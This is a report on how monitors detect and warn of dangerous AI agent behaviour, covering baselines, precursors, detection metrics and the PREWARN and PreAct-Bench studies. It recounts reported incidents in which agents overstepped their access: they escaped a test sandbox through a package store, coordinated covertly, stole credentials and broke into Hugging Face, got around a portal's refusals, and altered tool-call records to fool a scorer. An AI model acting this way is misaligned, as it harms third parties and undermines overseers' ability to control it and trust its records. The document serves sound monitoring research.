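# Per-Deployment Baselines and Precursor Monitoring for Dangerous Behaviour in AI Systems

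## What a monitor for dangerous episodes does

In AI safety, a monitor is software that reads what an AI system does while in use and raises an alarm when the behaviour looks dangerous. Developers want monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The worry is mostly about agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company database, and that work through long tasks with little human supervision.

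Suppose a company runs the same model as a coding agent that edits the company's software and runs tests, a bank assistant that looks up customers' accounts and answers their questions, and a research agent that browses the web and writes reports. Normal behaviour differs between these roles even though the model is the same. The coding agent opens a command line hundreds of times a day, but the bank assistant should never open one. Looking up customer records is ordinary work for the bank assistant but would be alarming from the research agent. A single monitor for all three would be cheaper, so the company has to decide whether the monitor needs a separate baseline for each role, how long it must observe a role before it can detect abnormal behaviour, and whether a detector that works on the coding agent will also work on the bank assistant.

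### What a monitor can read

The most obvious evidence for a monitor to read is the agent's actions, including the commands it runs, the tools it calls, the files it opens and the results it gets back. Harm happens through actions, so a complete record of them leaves little out. But a single action is often ambiguous (a request for a password file may be routine maintenance), and it may be finished before its purpose is clear. A monitor can also read the text the agent sends to users, colleagues or other agents.

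Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, can state a plan before the agent carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, recommends investing in monitors that read the chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. It acknowledges that such monitors miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform monitors that read actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

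There is now some evidence for the fragility too, though it is more indirect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

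Besides the text, a monitor can read the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it produces each token (a word or a fragment of one). An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so a simple probe adds almost no computation. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

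The monitor's builder also has to choose what will read the agent's activity. Fixed rules and small classifiers take little compute. Taylor and colleagues say it is now common to have another language model review the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, alongside traditional security and network monitoring.

### From a reading to an alarm

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) divides a monitor into a scorer and a threshold τ. The scorer gives each position t in the model's output a score s_t between 0 and 1, using only the information available at that moment. The monitor flags the position if s_t ≥ τ, and the first flagged position is the first alarm. In the paper, the positions are tokens in a single response, but for an agent they can be steps, such as individual tool calls.

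To choose τ, the company decides how many false alarms it will tolerate and then looks at harmless runs. Suppose it tolerates alarms on 1% of harmless runs and has 1,000 on file. It ranks them by each run's highest score and sets τ just above the eleventh-highest, so that no more than ten raise an alarm. The choice of runs matters a good deal. If they all came from the coding agent, τ reflects how high that agent normally scores, and the bank assistant's harmless runs may score quite differently.

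In practice, a single alarm is seldom conclusive. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system that OpenAI described in October 2026 starts with activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible even though this causes some false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code on the evidence in an isolated environment. OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, to check what they miss. Its internal coding traffic and its largest reinforcement-learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

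Monitors are layered this way largely to save computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of output classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the heavier analysis only on the small share that looked risky. They propose that companies also sort deployments by risk, and put more resources into monitoring an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than one that summarises meeting notes.

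### Deployments, runs and episodes

A deployment is one AI system in one setting, with its own model version, instructions, tools, users and tasks. The company above has one model and three deployments. Switching to a new model version also creates a new deployment. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), reporting on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, points out that after such a switch the monitor keeps evaluating the new model against the old one until someone updates the rules.

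A run is one continuous piece of work by an AI system, from its instruction to its end, and a trace is the record of a run. A dangerous episode is a stretch of one or more runs in which the system takes or attempts serious unauthorised or harmful actions. The onset is the first step or token of the episode. For example, suppose a coding agent has to repair a failing test. At step 40 a server denies it access to a database, and at step 41 it begins searching configuration files for other passwords. The onset is step 55, when the agent logs in with a colleague's credentials and starts copying customer data.

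The password search at step 41 is a candidate precursor. A precursor is a measurable sign that appears more often before an onset than when no episode follows. If coding agents search configuration files just as often in runs that end harmlessly, the search is not a precursor, even if it looks suspicious in hindsight. If the monitor raises its first alarm at step 43, the lead time (the interval between the first alarm and the onset) is twelve steps.

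Someone could reasonably object that the episode began at step 41, with the search itself. Such judgement calls are unavoidable, and they are hard even in simple cases, such as responses that collapse into a repetition loop. When De Negri and colleagues studied these loops, a language model marked where each one began, and human reviewers then moved the mark in 8% to 26% of the cases they confirmed, depending on the model and the test set. The start of an agent's unauthorised access is surely harder to identify than the start of a loop.

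The monitor compares new behaviour against a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour. A pooled baseline draws on many deployments, while a per-deployment baseline draws on one deployment's history or on a specification of what that deployment may do. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, in *When AI agents slip the leash*, that many organisations roll out agents without clearly specifying what the agents may do, so their monitors check against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

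Advice to "watch for longer" can mean widening the run window or lengthening the baseline period. The run window is how much of a run, or of a group of runs, the monitor reads before it judges. The baseline period is how long the operator observes a deployment before using its baseline. A monitor could have a baseline built from three months of history and still judge every tool call in isolation. Arora expects current monitors to miss, among other behaviours, slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. Catching either calls for a wider run window, and a longer baseline period would not obviously help.

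### Classifying, detecting and warning

Writers on monitoring often use "detect" for three different jobs. A monitor can classify a finished run, which helps operators investigate and count incidents. It can flag an episode under way, which gives the operator a chance to limit the damage. It can also warn before an episode starts, and only this lets the operator prevent it.

A monitor that reviews a session only after it ends can classify that session but cannot warn of trouble during it, however good its detector is. It may still give warning of trouble in a later session. In June 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both reviewed their internal coding agents this way, in OpenAI's case about 30 minutes after the session ended. By October, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI was checking its internal coding traffic at the end of each turn and was moving towards checks at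 least every 30 minutes.

The choice of onset matters as much. After its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the result: an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. If the escape is the onset, the monitor detected an episode half an hour late. If the break-in is the onset, the monitor warned more than a day ahead. Both descriptions are correct. (The replay was also a test on an incident that OpenAI already knew about, which is an easier exam than the next incident will be.)

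*PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts an agent's failure from the trace so far. Training it to look further ahead made its alarms come earlier but did not always increase the share of failures it caught.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose the company applies a monitor to 10,000 finished runs and later determines which ones contained a dangerous episode. The counts here are invented.

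| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of runs that contain a dangerous episode, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Recall is the share of dangerous runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 40 in 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs on which it raises an alarm, here 199 in 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 40 in 239, or about 17%. Although the false-alarm rate is only 2%, human reviewers receive about five false alarms for every true one because harmless runs are so much more common.

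Plain accuracy is nearly useless for judging this monitor. It classifies 97.9% of runs correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% correctly.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random dangerous run above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 50 × 9,950 = 497,500 such pairs, and the AUROC is the share that the detector orders correctly, with ties counting half. The AUROC gives little information about performance at any particular threshold. The counts in the table are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.784 to 0.996, depending on how the detector ranks the runs within each side of the alarm threshold.

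AUROC over whole runs also ignores timing, which is De Negri and colleagues' main complaint. The repetition loops in their study continue until the model reaches its length limit, so a rule that fires only on the last token of a response that has reached the limit gets an almost perfect AUROC. The rule can never warn anyone, because the loop is over when it fires.

### Monitoring in late 2026

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers poorly understand how well they work and where they fail. A companion post, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical.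 In the institute's own tests of models before release, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Meanwhile, pre-deployment checks have become less dependable. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. That leaves more for monitors to catch afterwards, but the US standards agency NIST found no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI systems in use, in a report summarised in Gauci's *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (2026).

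### Three claims to test

The company's decision depends on three claims. The first is that each deployment needs its own baseline, because a pooled baseline will miss too much or raise too many alarms. The second is that observation must be long, whether that means a wide run window or a long baseline period. The third is that detectors do not transfer, so one fitted to the coding agent will fail on the bank assistant, and perhaps on the next version of the coding agent.

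OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* comes close to all of them. It says that what the company learns from monitoring real use depends on the workload, that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that findings from internal use may not carry over to other settings. These are sensible cautions from people who run such monitors, but the post gives no measurements for them and doesn't say how likely the last two problems are.

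Some of the claims can hold without the others. A detector might rank the bank assistant's runs well but have its threshold in the wrong place. Recalibration (resetting the threshold for the new deployment without retraining the detector) would then fix the problem with a modest sample of harmless runs. If all three claims hold in full, the company needs three monitors and a long period of observation for each, and it has to start again with every new model version.

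## Where candidate warning signs come from

Developers find candidate precursors by working backwards from incidents, collecting near misses, deducing which steps a harm requires, or training a classifier on human-labelled traces. Most start with incidents, and two from mid-2026 give a fair idea of how useful that approach is.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but all could install software from the same internal package store. Agents began leaving each other messages in this store, and later used it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,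 and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The table lists the main events from OpenAI's technical report. In the table, onset means 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face production server first returned its internal configuration to an agent.

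| Date | Event | Time before onset | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package store | 12 weeks | None reported |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message there, asking for a missing file | 8½ weeks | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | 6½ weeks | An internal team sees message-board use and disallowed internet access |
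| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store and scan the network | 2 weeks | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The store is down after heavy use by agents | 5 days | An alert; staff find the takeover, shut the store down and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | 3 days | None reported |
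| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and shares them | 19 hours | None reported |

On 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July. On 19 July, eight days after the attack began, a different set of agent actions triggered the alert that exposed it.

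All these alerts came from ordinary security and system monitoring. OpenAI monitored chains of thought at the time, but mainly for internal coding agents rather than research workloads such as this test. That was unlucky, because the agents' reasoning was unusually plain. METR found that agents acknowledged the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. This fits the early alert in the replay described above.

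The records of the agents' actions were less dependable. Many agents looked for ways to make their records show a legitimate solution, and METR found altered tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These alterations were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. If METR is right, a monitor that reads only actions relies on a record the agent may be able to change.

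Some of the early signs were themselves dangerous episodes. On 26 May agents used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face (OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack), and on 26 June agents took over the package store. A monitor that promptly detected unauthorised access would have caught a smaller episode weeks before the larger July attack, without having to predict anything.

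A warning sign is less useful if it often turns up in harmless work. A network scan, for example, means little when the agent's task is to hack something. Use of the message board looks much more specific. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. But these agents shared one board and one plan, so this is closer to a single observation than to 533. Agents had also used earlier boards since May without mounting an attack on this scale.

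METR's transcripts cannot be used to estimate a rate for harmless runs, because OpenAI selected them by searching for use of the board or for traces of the intrusion. OpenAI's figures do allow one useful comparison. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

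That is a strong association, and an operator could know about it before a run starts, but it would make a poor alarm because most of the agents it flagged would not have used the board. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each task went to roughly the same number of them, at least 4,000 agents had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents in total used the board.

The lead time also depends on whether a monitor looks at individual runs or the whole group. Once the attack was under way, new agents joined it soon after they found the board. A monitor that judged each of those runs separately would have had little warning, although the group had been showing signs for weeks.

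### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour by its models. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, on 11 August the search found a second incident. On 18 June, almost a month before the Hugging Face attack, an agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

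The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first used the portal as academics ordinarily do. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and reached non-public files. OpenAI says the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

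The refusals were visible beforehand. They seem to have come from the same task as the access, so the lead time was probably hours at most, and perhaps minutes. No monitor at OpenAI or the Australian government is known to have raised an alarm. OpenAI found the access 54 days later and told the Australian government 30 days after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

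Harmless cases for comparison are missing here too. The agent may have visited three other Australian health and crime-statistics sites. The deputy prime minister initially described those visits as "entirely normal", while OpenAI referred to unintended actions involving several government sites. Even if all three visits were normal, they are far too few to estimate how often research agents meet refusals and take no further action.

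In both incidents, the agents had to reach the internet before they could break into anything there. Any internet access by the agents in the isolated test was a breach and deserved an alarm, but internet access was part of the research agent's job. This matters for baselines because no pooled rule about internet access would have suited both deployments.

### Trying again after a refusal

Both incidents suggest that an agent trying again after being denied access is a warning sign. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls denied an agent access to the internet, and it then got out through the package store. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

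But ordinary persistence looks the same. A coding agent that gets a permission error will often correct its command and run it again, and its users would complain if it didn't. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent, and still describes persistence as valuable. It adds that an intelligent agent's hidden shortcuts are often what a developer wants, which makes it hard to separate useful behaviour from dangerous behaviour.

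Suppose the company from the previous section has 10,000 runs on file, of which 50 contain a dangerous episode. The agent tries again after a refusal in 45 of the 50 dangerous runs and in 1,990 of the 9,950 harmless ones. The sign is a precursor, since it appears in 90% of dangerous runs and only 20% of harmless ones. But 2,035 runs contain it, and only 45 of those, about 2%, are dangerous, so a reviewer would open about 45 traces to find one dangerous run. These counts are invented, because neither incident shows how often the sign appears in harmless runs.

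What an agent tries after being blocked is probably more informative than the fact that it keeps trying. It is normal for the agent to repeat the request, ask the user for access or look for another public source, but not to use credentials nobody gave it or repurpose a service to get around the block. If these abnormal responses appeared in 40 of the dangerous runs and 100 of the harmless ones, about 29% of the runs that contained them would be dangerous.

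The narrower sign would still miss some cases. The agents that built the first message board in May used credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no vulnerability, so a monitor for stolen credentials or exploits would not have flagged them.

Refusal and retry rates presumably differ by role as well. The company's coding agent routinely runs into permission errors, whereas the bank assistant should rarely get one. A retry might be normal for the coding agent but worth an alarm for the bank assistant. This is a reasonable argument for per-deployment baselines, but to confirm it, someone has to measure the rates in each role.

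### Hindsight

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Both comments are fair, but they invite hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. An investigator who starts from a harm reads back through the record until something looks ominous. Many of the transcripts in this case ran to millions of tokens, and an investigator can nearly always find something ominous in a record that long.

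An incident shows that a sign came before a harm, but not that harm usually follows the sign. In the invented example, investigators can learn from incidents how often the sign appears when a run is dangerous (45 in 50). The operator needs to know how often a run is dangerous when the sign appears (45 in 2,035). Calculating that requires counting the harmless runs that contain the sign, and incident investigators have little reason to collect harmless runs.

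Hindsight bias affects some entries in the table more than others. It is a good reason to distrust the sign from 20 April, which was just one odd file in a package store at the time and is a warning sign only to someone who knows what happened in July. By 27 June, however, responders knew that agents under test were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. This breached the isolation the test depended on and would have justified stopping the run even if nothing worse had followed, so hindsight bias is a poor excuse for the June decision.

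### Near misses

A near miss is a run in which a dangerous episode began, or almost began, but did no serious harm, often because a control held. OpenAI's report describes a good example from 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get internet access through the package store and failed. The impossible task, the blocked access and the attempt to misuse the store were all present in this run, 18 days before other agents succeeded with the same kind of attempt.

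Near misses should be more common than incidents, and they include cases where a warning sign appeared but no harm followed. Few people have collected them systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases routinely and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

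Developers can also invite outsiders to produce near misses on purpose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This kind of exercise finds gaps in a monitor before an agent does. It is less useful for finding precursors, because a person imitating a misbehaving agent may not leave the same traces as a real one.

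Collections of near misses also suffer from selection, since someone had to notice each case and think it worth writing down. The 44 cases come with no count of the runs they were drawn from, so they can't show how often near misses occur. A random sample of unflagged activity, such as the 5% that OpenAI now forwards for review, is better suited to estimating that because it isn't chosen on suspicion. A control that works also prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened next, so nobody knows what the agent of 8 May would have done with an internet connection.

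### Working out the steps in advance

Some candidate warning signs can be identified without a past incident. To break into an outside company from an isolated environment, an agent must first find a way out, and it then needs a weakness or credentials that will let it in. These steps have to come before the harm, regardless of the agent or its reasons. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had a way out three days before the onset and their first usable credentials 19 hours before it.

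Hindsight has little influence on candidates of this kind, because an analyst can write them down before anything goes wrong. If a step is necessary and the monitor can detect it, it will appear in every episode of that type. But a necessary step may also be very common, as internet access is for a research agent. The analyst can also overlook a route. OpenAI's designers knew that agents might try to reach the internet, and provided the internal package store partly so that the agents wouldn't need to.

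OpenAI is now defining triggers for escalation along these lines, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of other organisations' security controls. Two of the three describe a breach more than its precursors. That may well be the right choice, because a monitor that reliably caught the first small breach would have stopped the July attack, and an attempt to get around a boundary is easier to define than signs that an attempt might follow.

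### Learning the signs from labelled traces

The remaining approach is to train a classifier on many runs labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier can pick up patterns that no analyst would have listed. It needs harmless runs for comparison, which incidents don't provide, so researchers often generate both kinds.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), from a group at King's College London and other institutions, is the most direct test so far of whether the part of a run before the harm contains any useful information. It contains 1,000 synthetic runs in academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, write the runs in pairs. Both runs in a pair carry out the same task, but one serves a hidden unethical objective, such as steering PhD admissions towards chosen candidates. Each step is meant to look defensible on its own. The researchers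 cut the unethical runs just before the first overtly unethical act, and the monitor has to judge from the remaining steps.

In the first drafts, steps in the unethical runs often contained phrases such as "frame as", which gave the objective away. A detector trained on these drafts would have learned the generator's wording rather than signs of unethical behaviour. The researchers replaced these phrases with neutral ones and rejected any rewrite that changed more than a quarter of a step's words.

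They score monitors by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Half of the runs are unethical, so a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The baseline for judging a monitor is therefore 0.667 rather than zero.

| Monitor, reading everything before the overt act | F1 |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini (which also wrote the runs) | 0.852 |
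| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 |
| Activation probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 |
| Flagging every run | 0.667 |
| Qwen3Guard models (three sizes) | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The human score somewhat overstates how well people did. They judged only a fifth of the runs, and the researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3. Agreement between the remaining annotators was moderate. Still, humans and the better language models clearly detected some warning signs in the steps before the act. The probe's 0.774 is less impressive than it looks because the floor is 0.667. The Qwen3Guard models are guardrails, classifiers trained to recognise unsafe prompts and responses. They score far below the floor because they miss most of the unethical runs, which were designed to contain nothing openly unsafe.

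The signal was also stronger close to the act, so earlier warnings were less accurate. The researchers repeated the test with only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the steps before the act, and scores generally rose as monitors received more steps. Monitors also did worse when individual steps looked more innocent, which suggests that they relied partly on suspicious details rather than on where the whole run was heading.

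Reasoning mode (a written chain of thought before the answer) lowered the average score of every Qwen3 model in the study. The 4B model's score fell by 0.017, and the 30B model's fell by 0.208 to 0.588. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify the errors, and two types stood out. The models judged steps one at a time, and they trusted anything that followed a formal procedure.

Reasoning may still help some monitors. When the researchers reweighted the results as if only 8% of runs were unethical, reasoning raised the 8B model's precision from 0.45 to 0.83, though the share of unethical runs it missed also rose from 32% to 45%. For that model, reasoning mostly made alarms rarer and more reliable. The 30B model did not benefit in this way. Its misses rose from 27% to 52%, and its precision fell slightly.

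The same reweighting changes the ranking of the top models. Gemma3-27B beats GPT-5.4 on F1, but about two-thirds of its alarms would be false if 8% of runs were unethical. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but would miss 31% of the unethical runs. *PreAct-Bench* calls this a test "in the wild", but the runs are the same synthetic ones. The 8% comes from the share of malicious requests among users' queries, which the researchers acknowledge is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

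The researchers also tried four of the monitors on two older datasets, and all four scored higher there than on *PreAct-Bench*. On *Insider Trading*, 300 synthetic transcripts about an agent that may be trading on inside information, GPT-5.4 scored 0.970, Qwen3-8B without reasoning 0.936 and the probe 0.862. On *DecomposedHarm*, which splits harmful goals into harmless-looking steps, the same three scored 0.844, 0.864 and 0.803. Qwen3-8B scored higher than the probe on both datasets but lower on *PreAct-Bench* (0.727 against 0.774). Even among synthetic datasets, which monitor scores higher can depend on the dataset.

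A more basic difference from real incidents is that the unethical runs in *PreAct-Bench* have a hidden objective from the first step, so even the early steps may carry traces of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with an ordinary test task, and many turned to cheating only when they could not solve it. Before that point, their behaviour may have contained no warning signs. The synthetic runs are also only five to ten steps long, while some of the real agents worked for days.

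## Testing whether a signal warns before the harm

A monitor can separate dangerous runs from harmless ones almost perfectly and still give no warning before the harm. The coding agent from earlier logs in with a colleague's credentials at step 55. Suppose one monitor gives its highest score, 0.9, at step 43, while the agent is still searching configuration files, and another gives its highest score, also 0.9, at step 70, after the agent has copied customer data. Only the first gives the operator a chance to prevent the login, but both have an AUROC of 1 if no harmless run scores above 0.3, because AUROC over whole runs typically uses only each run's highest score.

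De Negri and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a real activation probe that had an AUROC of 0.9998. They changed when its high scores occurred, but left the highest score of each response as it was, so the AUROC stayed the same. Of the failures the original probe flagged, it raised the first alarm before the onset in 24%. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each response, this rose to 96%. When they kept only the highest score and set all the others to the minimum, it fell to 1%. (The shuffled version is not a usable monitor, because it moves scores from after the onset to before it.)

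The study's evaluation protocol, PREWARN, is meant for any failure with an identifiable onset, but so far it has been applied only to repetition loops in three small open models. A loop wastes computing power but isn't dangerous, and none of the models was working as an agent. The study provides good evidence on how to test a warning signal, but only weak evidence on whether anyone can predict that an agent will break into a computer system.

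### The PREWARN protocol

The first step is to mark the onset of each failure. For a loop, the onset is the first token of the first pass, before any text has repeated. In this study, Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, marked the loops, and human reviewers checked all 1,024 of its verdicts in the test sets.

Next, the researchers set the threshold τ using validation data separate from the test data. If they chose τ after seeing the test results, they could pick whichever value made the alarms look earliest. As described earlier, they choose the lowest value that stays within the false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of healthy responses on which they will accept an alarm. An operator who worries more about misses than false alarms can set a budget for misses instead.

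The monitor then runs on the test responses with τ unchanged. For each failing response, the researchers compare the position a of the first alarm with the position o of the onset, and calculate three main figures:

- The detection rate is the share of failing responses with any alarm at all.
- The early-warning rate is the share of those flagged responses in which a < o.
- The lead is the median of a − o over the flagged responses, so a negative lead is a warning.

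The early-warning rate excludes failures that the monitor missed. A monitor that flagged only one loop in a hundred would have a perfect early-warning rate if it flagged that one early, so the figure means little without the detection rate.

The last step is to compare the signal with a random monitor, which flags each token with the same small probability. The researchers set that probability so that the random monitor uses the same false-alarm budget as the signal. The random monitor has no information about loops, but some of its alarms precede the onset by chance. Its first alarm is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a response, so this happens more often when loops start late. An early-warning rate of 0.3 would therefore be good for a model that starts looping almost immediately and poor for one that starts looping halfway through.

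### Results on repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues collected 3,630 prompts from seven sources, covering mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. Three models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each answered every prompt ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. On the main test set, between 3% and 9% of responses looped.

The main monitors were frozen probes, which read the activations at one layer without changing the model. The researchers trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. The table gives the results at a 5% false-alarm budget.

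| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the test set | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC, length-only rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Detection rate, frozen probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Early-warning rate, length-only rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Early-warning rate, frozen probe | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
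| Median first alarm, frozen probe | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |

The length-only rule fires on the last token of a response that has reached the length limit. It has a higher AUROC than the probe on two of the three models, but its alarm typically comes about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began. On Apertus and Llama, the probes give warnings before the loop starts. On Mistral, the probe detects nearly every loop, but usually after the loop has started.

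Five other untrained rules, which measured repetition in the text or the model's confidence in its next token, did little better than chance. The best of them had an early-warning rate of 0.30 on Apertus, 0.36 on Llama and 0.20 on Mistral. This makes sense, because text does not repeat until the loop has completed once.

De Negri and colleagues hold that a monitor warns only to the extent that its early-warning rate exceeds that of random alarms, which seems too harsh. Random alarms flag only about a third of the loops, so they warn of about 8% of all loops on Apertus, 10% on Llama and 6% on Mistral. The probes warn of 66%, 59% and 26%, with roughly the same number of false alarms. An operator should care more about this comparison, because detecting other loops late lowers a monitor's early-warning rate without reducing the number of loops it warns of. The early-warning rate is still useful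 for judging whether the timing of the alarms carries any information.

AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing between probes. The researchers trained 27 versions on Apertus and ranked them by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each one flagged on the test set. Ranking them by AUROC on the validation data gave a rank correlation of only 0.33 with this order (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Ranking them by the share of those 256 tokens flagged in the validation data gave a correlation of 0.94, which makes that share a better basis for choosing a probe to give early warnings.

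The researchers also trained small adapters, extra weights in the layers below the probe, to make the model's activations easier to read. The adapted probes flagged more than twice as many of the tokens just before the onset, but at the same layer the early-warning rate rose only from 0.66 to 0.70 on Apertus, from 0.59 to 0.65 on Llama and from 0.26 to 0.31 on Mistral. Most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. The adapters also need a second pass through part of the model, which removes much of a probe's saving in computation.

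### Stricter budgets and new prompts

The early-warning rate depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The next table gives the frozen probes' rates at three false-alarm budgets. The last row covers competitive programming and medical reasoning, two sources that the researchers kept out of training and validation.

| Prompts and budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
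| Familiar sources, 10% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Familiar sources, 5% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Familiar sources, 1% | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| New sources, threshold set for 5% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

At a 1% false-alarm budget, the median alarm comes after the onset on all three models, even though the probes still detect at least 89% of the loops. So as the threshold gets stricter, the monitor stops giving advance warning well before it starts missing many failures. Many operators would consider even a 1% false-alarm rate too high for dangerous episodes, which are presumably much rarer than loops.

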